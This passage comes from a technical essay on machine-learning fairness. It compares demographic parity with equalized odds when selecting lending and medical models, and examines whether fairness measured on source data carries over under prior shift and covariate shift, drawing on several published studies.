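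A small parity gap does not guarantee a small equalized-odds gap, because the differences in TPR and FPR between the groups can have opposite signs and cancel. In the earlier example with ten women and ten men, swapping the outcomes of one approved and one refused man lowered the men's TPR by 0.2 and raised their FPR by 0.2. Half of the men were repayers, so the two changes cancelled in the acceptance rate, and the parity gap stayed at 0 while the equalized-odds gap rose to 0.20.

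The possibility that differences cancel matters more when selecting a model than when auditing a single one. A lender that searches a large pool for the smallest parity gap will find candidates with small differences in TPR and FPR, but also those whose large differences happen to cancel.

### When the base rates differ

A perfect classifier has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0 in both groups, so its acceptance rates equal the base rates, π₁ and π₀. Its parity gap is |π₁ − π₀|, although its equalized-odds gap is 0. *Fairness Metrics* (Garg et al.) derives the parity gap of any model that satisfies equalized odds as (TPR − FPR) × |π₁ − π₀|, so among such models, those that better separate positives from negatives have larger parity gaps.

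Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply to the lender, and 50% of the men (group 1) and 30% of the women (group 0) would repay. The lender is choosing between two models.

| Candidate | Group | TPR | FPR | Acceptance rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Men | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.900 |
| A | Women | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.900 |
| B | Men | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.860 |
| B | Women | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.868 |

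Candidate A satisfies equalized odds exactly. Candidate B satisfies demographic parity exactly, by approving men less often than women with the same repayment outcome. Out of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, it refuses 110 of the 500 men who would repay but only 6 of the 300 women who would. It approves 30 of the 500 men who would default and 126 of the 700 women who would. In the decomposition, the gap among those who would repay contributes −0.10 and the gap among those who would default contributes −0.06, which together cancel the +0.16 from the base rates.

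| Candidate | Accuracy | Parity gap | Odds gap | Accuracy minus parity gap | Accuracy minus odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.740 | **0.900** |
| B | 0.864 | 0 | 0.16 | **0.864** | 0.704 |

A lender using the proxy rule would choose B by a wide margin, but one that could compute equalized odds would choose A by an even wider margin. The lender would also choose B if it set an accuracy floor at 95% of A's accuracy or compared the models by their distance to the ideal point. The weight on the parity gap would have to be below 0.225 for the lender to choose A. B is a reasonable choice for a lender that wants equal acceptance for its own sake, but not for one that uses parity as a stand-in for equalized odds.

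The rule could even reject a model that makes no mistakes. A perfect classifier would have an accuracy of 1 and a parity gap of 0.20 here, so its score would be 0.80, lower than B's. It would also score lower than a model that approves exactly 40% of each group, choosing repayers first. That model refuses 100 of the 500 men who would repay and approves 100 of the 700 women who would default. It has an accuracy of 0.90, no parity gap and an equalized-odds gap of 0.17. No model with equal acceptance rates can be more accurate for these two equal-sized groups.

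### When both gaps can be zero

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, prove that a model can meet both criteria only if the base rates are equal or its TPR equals its FPR. In the second case, the model is no better than a random draw. The proof sets the third term of the decomposition to zero. *Fairness Metrics* had already reached the same result, but the later paper also explains geometrically what happens when someone enforces parity anyway.

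Its example is a bank that preselects mortgage applicants. Of 6,000 experienced workers, a third would repay on time, and of 2,000 young workers, a tenth would. Suppose the bank wants to preselect 30% of each group. Many pairs of FPR and TPR give that acceptance rate. Plotting TPR against FPR for these pairs gives a straight line with slope −(1 − π)/π, where π is the share of the group that would repay. The slope is −2 for the experienced workers and −9 for the young ones. Young defaulters outnumber young repayers nine to one, so if the bank lowers the young group's FPR by one percentage point, it must raise the group's TPR by nine points to keep the acceptance rate at 30%.

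The two lines have different slopes, so they cross only once, at the point where TPR and FPR are both 0.30. A bank at that point preselects 30% of repayers and 30% of defaulters, as it would by choosing 30% of applicants at random. Anywhere else on the lines, the groups must differ in TPR, FPR or both. Bargh and colleagues work through four possible models and give their rates, from which the accuracies and gaps can be calculated.

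| Model | TPR (experienced / young) | FPR (experienced / young) | Parity gap | Odds gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Equal TPR and FPR | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Equal acceptance and TPR | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.10 / 0.26 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| Equal acceptance and FPR | 0.45 / 0.80 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.64 |

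The proxy rule chooses well in this pool. The third model scores highest whether the bank subtracts the parity gap from the accuracy (a score of 0.81) or the odds gap (a score of 0.73). But the rule ranks the fourth model second, with a score of 0.64. If the bank could use the odds gap, that model would score 0.47 and come last. Three of the four models have a parity gap of 0, so the rule ranks those three by accuracy alone.

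A bank can also enforce parity with a single model that scores applicants, by setting a different cutoff for each group. Suppose any given cutoff would produce the same TPR and FPR in both groups. To equalize acceptance rates, the bank has to lower the cutoff for the group with the lower base rate. This raises that group's TPR and FPR above the other group's, as candidate B does for women.

Bargh and colleagues work at the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security. In its framework for assessing risk profiling, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends checking whether each group's share of the people selected matches its share of the population. Bargh and colleagues prove that this check, which was also used in an investigation into Dutch student grants, is equivalent to demographic parity. They warn that neither parity nor a disparity shows whether TPR and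 FPR are equal across groups. They recommend that investigators look for, or at least estimate, a difference in base rates before interpreting the result.

### What accuracy adds

The proxy rule also uses accuracy, which does put some limit on the equalized-odds gap. A group's error rate is the sum of its two kinds of mistakes:

$$\text{error}_a = \pi_a(1-TPR_a) + (1-\pi_a)FPR_a$$

A group's error rate is the sum of its false negatives and false positives, each as a share of the whole group, so neither share can exceed the error rate. The false-negative rate, 1 − TPR, is therefore at most the error rate divided by the group's base rate, and the FPR is at most the error rate divided by one minus the base rate. Suppose a lender knows only that its model is 90% accurate for both men and women, and that 50% of men and 30% of women would repay. If all the mistakes about women were wrongful refusals,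 the model would refuse a third of the women who would repay. If all the mistakes about men were wrongful approvals, their FPR would be 0.20. The equalized-odds gap, the average of the TPR and FPR differences, would then be 0.27, the largest possible given what the lender knows. If the model were 99% accurate for both groups, the gap could not exceed 0.027.

These limits depend on the accuracy for each group, but the rule uses overall accuracy. A model can be 95% accurate overall and still be wrong about half the members of a group that makes up a tenth of the population.

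With a little more information, the lender could calculate the equalized-odds gap instead of bounding it. Accuracy and acceptance rate are both sums involving TPR and FPR, so if the lender knows both of them and the base rate for a group, it has two equations with two unknowns:

$$TPR_a = \frac{\text{acc}_a + AR_a - 1 + \pi_a}{2\pi_a} \qquad FPR_a = \frac{AR_a - \text{acc}_a + 1 - \pi_a}{2(1-\pi_a)}$$

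For women under candidate B, the first formula gives (0.868 + 0.42 − 0.70)/0.60 = 0.98 and the second gives (0.42 − 0.868 + 0.70)/1.40 = 0.18, as in the table.

Of the three inputs, the lender has only the acceptance rate for its target applicants. It could substitute source values for the other two, but the results are sensitive to errors in them. If the women's true base rate is 0.30 and the lender enters 0.35, the formula gives a TPR of 0.91 instead of 0.98. If it enters 0.28, the TPR comes out above 1, so the lender can at least tell that the inputs are inconsistent. Overestimating the accuracy by five percentage points would raise the women's calculated TPR by about eight points.

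The formulas also imply that two groups with the same base rate, acceptance rate and accuracy must have the same TPR and FPR, so a lender could verify equalized odds without calculating either. This check is misleading when the base rates differ. Candidate B looks close to ideal, with identical acceptance rates for men and women and accuracies of 0.860 and 0.868, but its equalized-odds gap is 0.16.

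### An accurate model with a large parity gap

High accuracy also limits how small the parity gap can be. A group's acceptance rate can differ from its base rate only through the model's mistakes, so it differs by at most the group's error rate. When a model makes few mistakes, its parity gap must be close to the difference between the groups' base rates.

Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan (2026), in *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy*, found a case of this. They trained neural networks to predict an outcome while hiding people's sex and keeping the demographic-parity gap small. One dataset was MEPS, a US survey of medical spending, where the task is to predict who has high healthcare use. They had labels for all their data, so they could also report the equalized-odds gap.

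| Dataset | Base-rate difference | Accuracy | Parity gap | Odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEPS | 0.119 | 97.6% | 0.126 | 0.021 |
| COMPAS | 0.141 | 67.1% | 0.036 | 0.067 |
| German Credit | 0.075 | 81.8% | 0.027 | 0.071 |
| Adult | 0.195 | 83.2% | 0.016 | 0.057 |

The model for MEPS has by far the largest parity gap of the four and the smallest equalized-odds gap. Its parity gap is almost the same as the base-rate difference, and given its accuracy, the gap could not have been much below 0.06. On Adult, the researchers reduced the parity gap to a small fraction of the base-rate difference, but the equalized-odds gap there is more than twice that of MEPS. (The Adult figure needs some caution, because the variation they report in the TPR difference is too large to fit with it.)

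Two further MEPS models come even closer to the theoretical case. When Ekanayake and colleagues removed either the privacy term or the fairness term from training, accuracy rose to 99.9% and the parity gaps were 0.118 and 0.119, respectively. Such high accuracy is unusual for predicting healthcare use and may mean that some of the 1,815 inputs nearly determine the outcome. That would be a problem for a study of healthcare, but it does not affect the arithmetic.

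These results compare different datasets, whereas a lender compares candidate models for the same task. The paper has one comparison of that kind, on MEPS. A rival method that adds random noise to the data for privacy was 94.3% accurate with a parity gap of 0.018. Its accuracy minus its gap is 0.925, against 0.850 for the researchers' own model, so the proxy rule would select the rival. The paper doesn't report the rival's equalized-odds gap. But the base rates differ by 0.119, so a parity gap of 0.018 means that the rival either has a different TPR or FPR for each sex or is poor at separating high users from the rest.

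In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) asked vision-language models whether people in celebrity photos had wavy hair. Their results show a complete reversal, like that between A and B. They report fairness between men and women as scores out of 100, where higher is fairer.

| Model | Accuracy | Parity score | Odds score |
|---|---|---|---|
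| Gemma 3 27B | 74.0 | 74.5 | 92.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 68.8 | 91.7 | 92.7 |

Gemma is more accurate than Qwen and equally fair by equalized odds, so those two measures give no reason to prefer Qwen. However, if each gap is taken as 100 minus the score, the proxy rule gives Qwen 60 points and Gemma 49. This is probably because wavy hair is more common among the women in these photos, so the model that recognises it better also gives more positive answers for women.

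### Do the gaps move together across many candidates?

Single cases show that the rule can fail, but not how often. To estimate how often it fails, one has to measure both gaps on many models for the same task and check whether models with small parity gaps also tend to have small equalized-odds gaps.

In *Finding Representative Group Fairness Metrics Using Correlation Estimations*, Anahideh, Nezami and Asudeh (2021) examined which of 16 fairness measures could stand in for the others. They divided the training data into four cells by group and outcome, drew a random share from each cell, and trained a model on the result. In each round, they trained 1,000 models this way, discarded those with an accuracy below 0.5, and calculated the correlation between each pair of measures. They averaged the correlations over 30 rounds, for five types of model on four datasets.

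On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan customers, demographic parity and equalized odds were highly correlated. When the researchers trained a model to reduce its equalized-odds gap, its demographic-parity gap also shrank. But the correlations between measures varied across datasets and model types. They were generally weaker for neural networks, which can learn more complicated boundaries between approvals and refusals.

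The way Anahideh and colleagues generated their models probably favours agreement between demographic parity and equalized odds. A training set with extra female repayers tends to produce a model that accepts more women, whether or not they would repay. Women's TPR, FPR and acceptance rate then rise together, so the first two terms of the decomposition have the same sign and cannot cancel. Training a model for parity, as with candidate B, instead rewards differences in TPR and FPR that offset the difference in base rates. A correlation measured on randomly resampled models may therefore not hold for a lender's pool of fairness-trained ones.

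The benchmark of Tan and colleagues is closer to the lender's situation, since most of its 14 training methods are meant to improve fairness. The correlations below compare the methods' ranking by parity score with their ranking by odds score, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Dataset | Prediction | Groups | Rank correlation | Range of odds scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facet | Visible face | Gender | above 0.99 | 83.4–98.9 |
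| HAM10000 | Malignant skin lesion | Age | 0.96 | 77.5–99.5 |
| CelebA | Wavy hair | Gender | 0.91 | 75.8–93.9 |
| Fitz17k | Malignant skin condition | Skin type | 0.52 | 93.7–99.3 |
| UTKFace | Gender | Race | 0.21 | 96.4–98.1 |

The proxy rule works considerably better than the worked examples suggest. The correlation between demographic parity and equalized odds is weak only on the two datasets where the methods hardly differ in equalized odds, so a wrong choice there makes little difference. On UTKFace, the method with the best parity score ranks tenth on equalized odds but is only 0.7 points behind the best.

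A strong correlation across the whole pool doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked method is a good choice, though. On CelebA, MCDP has the best parity score, 93.1, with an accuracy of 80.3 and an odds score of 89.6. GapReg has a parity score of only 75.9, but its accuracy is 85.6 and its odds score is 93.9. The proxy rule selects MCDP, even though GapReg is both more accurate and fairer by equalized odds. The researchers had also already used labelled validation data to choose each method's settings, so the 14 entries are tuned models, whereas a lender would have to choose among untuned ones.

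*Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* reports both demographic parity and equalized odds for its prompting experiments. For Mistral, Mixtral, Llama 70B and Claude, the prompting techniques improved demographic parity over the default model in 25 cases, and equalized odds also improved in 18 of those.

The seven failures are spread unevenly across datasets. On Adult, where the default models scored between 0.43 and 0.59 for equalized odds (1 is perfect), equalized odds improved in all seven cases. On a newer census income dataset, where the default scores were already between 0.89 and 0.99, it got worse in five cases out of six. The largest drop came from adding a selection of worked examples to Mistral's prompt. Accuracy stayed at 0.76 and the parity ratio rose from 0.86 to 0.99, so anyone using the proxy rule would have adopted the change, but the equalized-odds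 ratio fell from 0.89 to 0.59.

The decomposition offers an explanation. If a model has a large parity gap because it is stricter with one group, reducing the gap also reduces the differences in TPR and FPR. Once those differences are small, most of the remaining gap comes from the base rates, and reducing it further requires either making the model less informative or introducing TPR and FPR differences in the opposite direction. On this account, parity is more useful for eliminating the worst candidates than for choosing among the good ones.

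Accuracy may not be enough to choose among the good models either. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) retrained models many times on small samples of the same data and found that, for many datasets and model types, the difference in acceptance rates varied considerably more than accuracy did. In a pool like that, the parity gap largely determines which model scores best under simple subtraction, as it did for A and B, whose accuracies differ by 0.036 and parity gaps by 0.16.

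Some of the disagreement between the two gaps may be noise in the equalized-odds gap. TPR and FPR each use only part of a group's data, so they are harder to estimate than an acceptance rate. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) compared model rankings on the Bank dataset after preparing the data in different ways. The rankings changed under both measures, but less for demographic parity than for equalized odds. A lender with target labels for only a few people could therefore also choose badly with equalized odds. Collecting more labels would help with that, but more data would not remove the base-rate term from the parity gap.

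That term is largest where the base rates differ most, and models also tend to violate equalized odds more there. *FairBalance* (2021) trained ordinary logistic regression models on eight datasets and found larger equalized-odds violations where the groups' base rates in the training data were further apart. So the parity gap is hardest to interpret in the populations where a lender has most reason to worry about equalized odds.

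## Does fairness measured on the source data carry over to the target?

The lender has repayment records for its old customers, so it can compute each candidate's equalized-odds gap on the source data. The proxy rule instead uses the demographic parity gap on the new applicants. They are the right population, but parity is only a proxy for equalized odds, the measure the lender wants. Whether the source equalized-odds gap or the target parity gap ranks the candidates better depends on how the new applicants differ from the old customers.

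A fairness gap measured on the source data can mislead even when the source and target populations are alike. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) found that neural networks trained to be fair had noticeably different fairness gaps on training and test data, particularly when training data were scarce. The lender should therefore compute the gap on customers it held back from training. That gap is still noisy, since with 200 repayers of each sex and a true TPR of 0.87, the measured TPR difference has a standard error of about 0.03. In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) trained one model per dataset and found that its measured fairness varied widely across repeated samples of 1,000 people.

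### When only the base rates change

Suppose that 40% of both female and male customers in the old region repaid, while 60% of women and 40% of men in the new region would repay. Assume the change is a group-conditional prior shift, so repayers and defaulters of each sex resemble their counterparts in the old region. A candidate model approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups.

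The model's decision depends only on a person's inputs and group. If female repayers have the same inputs in both regions, the model approves the same share of them in both, and the same is true for the other three combinations of group and outcome. TPR stays at 0.8 and FPR at 0.2, so the equalized-odds gap is 0 in both regions. Asiaee and Aryan prove this for any model with fixed cutoffs, even if the cutoffs differ by group. Nonzero gaps also carry over, because every TPR and FPR does. A candidate with an odds gap of 0.07 on the source has the same gap on the target, so ranking the candidates by odds gap gives the same order on both.

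Acceptance rates do change. The identity from the first section can be rewritten as

$$AR_a = FPR_a + \pi_a\,(TPR_a - FPR_a)$$

so each extra percentage point of base rate adds TPR − FPR percentage points of approvals. The women's base rate rises by 0.20, which raises their acceptance rate by 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, from 0.44 to 0.56. The men's stays at 0.44. The parity gap has gone from 0 to 0.12, and the proxy rule takes 0.12 off the score of a model that has not become less fair.

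The rule may then select a model that is actually less fair. We call the model above C, and D is a version of it with a stricter cutoff for women, which gives them a TPR of 0.68 and an FPR of 0.08. The comparison below assumes equal numbers of women and men.

| Candidate | Validation accuracy | Target accuracy | Source parity gap | Target parity gap | Odds gap in both regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
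| C | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| D | 0.812 | 0.788 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |

Subtracting the demographic parity gap on the target from validation accuracy gives model D a score of 0.812 and model C 0.680, so the lender would choose D. Subtracting the equalized odds gap on the source instead gives C 0.800 and D 0.692, so the lender would choose C, which has better accuracy and equalized odds on the target. Measuring demographic parity on the source would also have led the lender to C, but only because the base rates happened to be equal there.

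Asiaee and Aryan also show that a useful model can hardly ever have equal acceptance rates in both places. Write the new base rates as π′. Parity on the source means that FPR₀ + π₀(TPR₀ − FPR₀) equals the same expression for group 1. Parity on the target means the same with π′ in place of π. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

$$(\pi'_0-\pi_0)(TPR_0-FPR_0) = (\pi'_1-\pi_1)(TPR_1-FPR_1)$$

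A model that approves people at random satisfies this because both sides are zero. If a model separates repayers from defaulters equally well in both groups, the two base rates must rise or fall by the same number of percentage points. Changing in the same proportion is not enough. If TPR − FPR is 0.6 in each group and the base rates double from 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.8, one acceptance rate rises by 0.12 and the other by 0.24. The theorem is about exact parity, though, and a small gap can stay small if the base rates barely move.

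Asiaee and Aryan tested these results on artificial data with two groups, varying the base rates from 0.1 and 0.7 to 0.7 and 0.1. The odds gap, which they calculate by adding the two differences, stayed near 0.03 (an average of about 0.015 per difference), while the parity gap ranged from almost zero to more than 0.2. They generated the data so that the assumption held exactly, so the experiment checks the algebra but can't show whether real populations change in this way.

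In another artificial test, they moved the base rates from 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.3. They compared an unadjusted model with one with group cutoffs set to equalize acceptance rates.

| Model | Target accuracy | Parity gap | Odds gap (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.827 | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| Equalized acceptance | 0.810 | 0.023 | 0.075 |

Even when target accuracy replaces validation accuracy, the adjusted model scores higher after the demographic parity gap is subtracted (0.787 to 0.721), although it is less accurate and its equalized odds gap is about five times as large.

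They also resampled the Adult census data within each combination of sex and income, which changes only the base rates. An unadjusted model had a parity gap of 0.149 when the two base rates were 0.20 and 0.25, 0.189 when they were 0.15 and 0.40, and 0.216 when they were 0.08 and 0.45. The base-rate term of the decomposition can account for at most 0.05 of the first gap, so the model clearly had different error rates for women and men. The parity gap reflected that difference, but it grew from 0.149 to 0.216 only because the base rates changed.

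Under this kind of shift, the lender has little reason to use demographic parity unless it wants equal acceptance rates for their own sake. It can measure the equalized odds gap on its old customers, and Asiaee and Aryan show that it can also estimate target accuracy without target labels.

### When the mix of applicants changes

Now suppose that people with the same inputs are as likely to repay as before, but the new region has a different mix of people. One input is the length of an applicant's order history. Among the existing female customers, 80% had a long history and were easy to classify, while 20% had a short one and were borderline cases.

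| Women | Share who repay | TPR | FPR | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long history | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Short history | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

The women's overall TPR in the old region was 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.87. The men had the same TPR, FPR and base rate as the women, so both gaps were 0.

In the new region, only 30% of the women have a long history. Everything else is the same, including the men's figures. The women's TPR falls to 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.67, so the model refuses 33% of the women who would repay, compared with 13% of the men who would. The odds gap is now 0.10, but in the lender's source data it is still 0. The women's acceptance rate has dropped from 0.408 to 0.328, which gives a parity gap of 0.08 on the target, so in this case the lender can detect a real problem from the parity gap that it would miss from the source odds gap.

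That warning depends on the model's FPR being the same for long and short histories. If short histories carry less information about repayment, we would expect the model to make more false approvals and false rejections on them. Suppose it approves 37% of the defaulters with short histories instead of 10%. Its acceptance rate is then 0.44 both for women with long histories and for women with short ones, so a change in the mix doesn't change the women's overall rate. If the men's rates again matched the women's in the old region, the parity gap is 0 in both regions. Yet the women's TPR falls by 0.20, and their FPR rises from 0.15 to 0.29. The true odds gap on the target is 0.17, although both of the numbers the lender was watching are 0.

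The lender can also see that the share of women with short histories has risen from 20% to 70%, and it knows from its old records how often the model was wrong about them. Under covariate shift, it can estimate the new error rates by giving those records more weight.

A gap that arises in this way doesn't mean that the model now predicts less well for any particular applicant. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) studied when the best possible predictor, which returns each person's true chance of a positive outcome, has the same error rates for different groups within one population. Equal error rates are not guaranteed if the groups differ in their mix of inputs, because the predictor makes more mistakes in a group with more borderline cases. Only one of the structures they considered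 guarantees equal error rates. In it, groups differ only in their base rates, people with the same outcome have the same distribution of inputs whatever their group, and the model doesn't use group membership.

### Which change occurred?

*Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives a condition under which each measure carries over. For equalized odds, the model's inputs must have the same distribution in source and target among people with the same group and outcome. For demographic parity, they must have the same distribution within each group, whatever the outcome. The lender can check the parity condition on unlabelled applicants, but this helps little because it can measure target parity directly. It can't check the condition for equalized odds, because it doesn't know which applicants would repay.

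The conditions apply only to inputs that the model uses, so dropping an input can sometimes satisfy them. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, a model predicts flu from age group, exposure to the virus and body temperature. Clinicians take the temperature at some sites, and patients report it at others. A model that doesn't use temperature is less affected by the choice of site.

Singh and colleagues tried this by predicting acute kidney injury from the records of about 24,000 intensive-care patients. They removed half of the women from the source and deleted one blood test for half of the target patients, then trained a model without that test. Adding an equalized-odds constraint on the source reduced the equalized-odds violation on the target by 47% and lowered a measure of predictive performance by 0.8%. They knew which input to drop because they had created the shift themselves,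 but a lender would need to work that out from its knowledge of the two regions.

The lender can't tell from unlabelled data whether fairness carries over to the target, as the earlier example of the app's customers showed. The model approves only regular customers, and the share of women who order regularly was 60% in the source and 78% in the new region. If the men matched the women in the source and have not changed since, the lender sees a parity gap of 0.78 − 0.60 = 0.18 on the target. The men's TPR is still 0.90 and their FPR is still 0.30, but the women's rates depend on what the lender assumes about how their data shifted.

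| Assumption about the women | TPR | FPR | Odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-conditional prior shift | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Covariate shift | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

If only the women's base rate has changed, the odds gap measured on the source data is exactly right for the target, and the parity gap doesn't indicate a real difference. The source odds gap is wrong if the mix of women has changed, in which case the parity gap does reflect a real difference.

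The two assumptions can also hold at once. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives an example with a single numerical input, where positive and negative cases fall in separate ranges, so the input determines the outcome. If only the base rate changes, people with a given input still have the same outcome, and people with a given outcome still have the same distribution of inputs. A lender whose inputs nearly determine repayment would therefore lose little by choosing the wrong assumption. A lender to people without a credit history would lose much more, because its inputs predict repayment less well.

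Both assumptions can also fail if the base rates and the link between inputs and outcomes change together. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) shows that unlabelled data can still identify the target if the change is sparse, meaning that the outcome and a few inputs may change, but the remaining inputs keep the same distribution among people who are alike in the outcome and those few inputs. The remaining inputs must also differ enough between these groups to tell them apart. The method doesn't work without a limit on how many inputs can change, so it too requires the lender to know something about the change beforehand.

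It helps to know how people got into the source data. If their chance of entering depended only on their group and outcome, repayers in the source resemble repayers from the same group elsewhere, and the difference from the target is a group-conditional prior shift. If it depended only on group and recorded inputs, as when an earlier scoring model decided who received a card, the difference is a covariate shift. Pfohl and colleagues study selection of this kind. When selection depends on the outcome together with the inputs or the group, even the best possible predictor for each group in the source can be systematically wrong in the target. They point out that nobody can detect this in the source data without knowing how the selection worked.

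### Chest X-rays from six sources

The largest test of whether source fairness predicts target fairness comes from medical imaging. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models on 357,167 chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections, from California, Maryland (two), Spain and Vietnam. The models predicted an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or no finding. The researchers compared groups by age, race, sex, and sex and race together. They used six training methods, most of them meant to improve fairness or remove reliance on group membership. They trained 3,456 models in total, using twelve settings and three random starts for each combination of prediction task, grouping and training method.

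Their fairness gap covers only one of the two error rates in equalized odds, the one they considered more dangerous for patients. For the three diseases, the gap is the difference between groups in how often the model misses the disease. For "no finding", it is the difference in how often the model labels a sick patient healthy.

Base rates varied widely between the collections. Fluid around the lungs appeared in 20.0% of the images from Boston, 38.6% of those from California and 5.9% of those from Spain. Statistical tests also found that images differed between collections within most demographic groups. These tests can't show which kind of shift took place, because a group's images also change overall when a disease becomes more common in that group, even if sick patients look the same as before.

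Models that performed well in Boston also tended to perform well elsewhere, but fairness carried over much less reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of prediction task and patient attribute, models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the correlation between the gaps in Boston and elsewhere was positive but below 0.5. The correlations ranged from −0.50, for a collapsed lung compared by sex and race, to 0.98, for fluid around the lungs compared by age.

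If only base rates had changed, the source and target gaps would have been equal apart from noise. The noise is considerable because only about 170 of the Boston test set's 5,027 images of Black women showed a collapsed lung, assuming it was as common among them as in the whole collection. But measurement noise pulls a correlation towards zero, so it wouldn't by itself produce a clearly negative one.

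One model shows where a new gap can come from. Yang and colleagues trained it in California to predict "no finding" and moved it to Boston. In California, it passed sick women and sick men as healthy at almost the same rate, with a difference of 0.1 percentage points. In Boston the difference was 3.2 points, because the error rate had risen by 3.9 points for women and by 0.8 for men. The study's preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), writes this as an identity:

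$$\text{target difference} = \text{source difference} + \text{change for group 1} - \text{change for group 2}$$

Here each difference is group 1's error rate minus group 2's. A source gap carries over when the move affects both groups equally, even if it makes the model worse for everyone. (The researchers set the cutoffs separately for each dataset. If this includes the datasets they used only for testing, some of the change may come from a different cutoff and not from different patients.)

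Yang and colleagues then compared eight rules for choosing a model using only Boston data. They kept the models whose overall performance was within 5% of the best standard model's. From these, each rule selected the model with the highest or lowest value of a particular measure. They compared each selected model's fairness gap on the target data with that of the oracle choice, the model with the smallest such gap, and averaged the difference over 42 combinations of target collection, task and attribute.

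Two selection rules left smaller fairness gaps on the target than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the source. Both choose the model whose representations of the images contain the least information about the patient's group. To measure this, the researchers froze each trained network and trained a simple classifier to predict the group from the network's representations. Models ranked higher when the classifier was less accurate.

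The paper reports a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ for the better of these two rules compared with choosing the smallest source gap. This p-value seems to come from comparing 1,000 resampled averages for each rule, so it depends on the number of resamples as well as the 42 settings, and it doesn't measure how much fairer the chosen models were.

None of the eight rules used images from the target, so the study doesn't test the proxy rule with a target parity gap. But the rules that did best are related to demographic parity, because a network whose representations contained no information about the group would have the same acceptance rate in every group, as with representation matching. A criterion closer to parity than to equalized odds was thus better at finding models with similar error rates in new hospitals. This is some support for the idea behind the proxy rule, though the models with the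 least group information still had some, and the researchers measured that information in the source. They also warn against removing all of it where group membership affects the disease, as sex does in breast cancer.

### How far can fairness move?

A lender that can't tell which shift it faces may still be able to limit the damage. The easiest case is a target that differs from the source only in each group's share of the population. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, define fairness through such changes. If a model approves 80% of one group and 40% of the other, its overall approval rate falls from 80% to 40% when the population changes from all first group to all second. This is the largest possible change, and its size, 0.4, equals the demographic-parity gap. They obtain the TPR difference in the same way, by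 varying each group's share of the people with a positive outcome.

A model with a small gap is therefore stable whatever the group composition turns out to be. For parity, this holds only if the distribution of inputs and outcomes within each group stays the same. A region with twice the share of women would meet this condition, unless women there also repaid more often than in the source data.

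For changes within groups, Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift*, derive a simple limit:

$$\text{DP gap}_T \le \text{DP gap}_S + |AR_{T,0}-AR_{S,0}| + |AR_{T,1}-AR_{S,1}|$$

In the example with model C, this gives 0 + 0.12 + 0 = 0.12, which equals the target gap. Jiang and colleagues use the limit to train models before any target data exist, by favouring networks whose average prediction for each group changes little when the weights change slightly. The same argument works for TPR, with the change in each group's TPR replacing the change in its acceptance rate, but the lender can't observe those changes without labels.

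Ehyaei and colleagues do bound equalized odds. They find the largest fairness gap that a given model could have in any population within a chosen distance of the source, where the gap is the larger of the TPR and FPR differences. They use a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far people's inputs would have to move to turn one population into the other. Their version doesn't allow anyone's group or outcome to change, so the base rates stay fixed and only the distribution of inputs within each group and outcome can shift. This is the reverse of group-conditional prior shift. Shifts of this kind include the example with short order histories, where the women's base rate stayed at 0.40 but the inputs of the women who repaid changed.

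The bound is easiest to picture in the version that limits how far each person's inputs can move. Only people near the cutoff can then get a different decision. Suppose a model has the same TPR for women and men, but narrowly approves 6% of female repayers and narrowly refuses 4% of male repayers. In the worst case, all of these women move below the cutoff and all of these men move above it, and the TPR difference becomes 0.10. Two models with equal source gaps can therefore have different worst cases, and the lender might prefer the one with fewer people near the cutoff.

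For parity, this bound leaves out any change in base rates, which was the entire problem with model C. This doesn't matter for equalized odds, since TPR and FPR depend only on the inputs of people with a given group and outcome. But the lender has to choose the distance. If it is too small, the true target may lie outside the range, and if it is too large, almost any model could have a large gap. The unlabelled applicants show how far women's inputs have moved overall, but not how far they have moved among women who would repay.

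## How does the selection rule change the reported fairness-accuracy trade-off?

Published comparisons of methods for training fairer models often give one accuracy and one fairness gap for each method, although each method can produce many candidate models. The reported numbers therefore depend on which candidates the researchers tried and how they chose among them, as well as on the method itself.

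### Three results from one method

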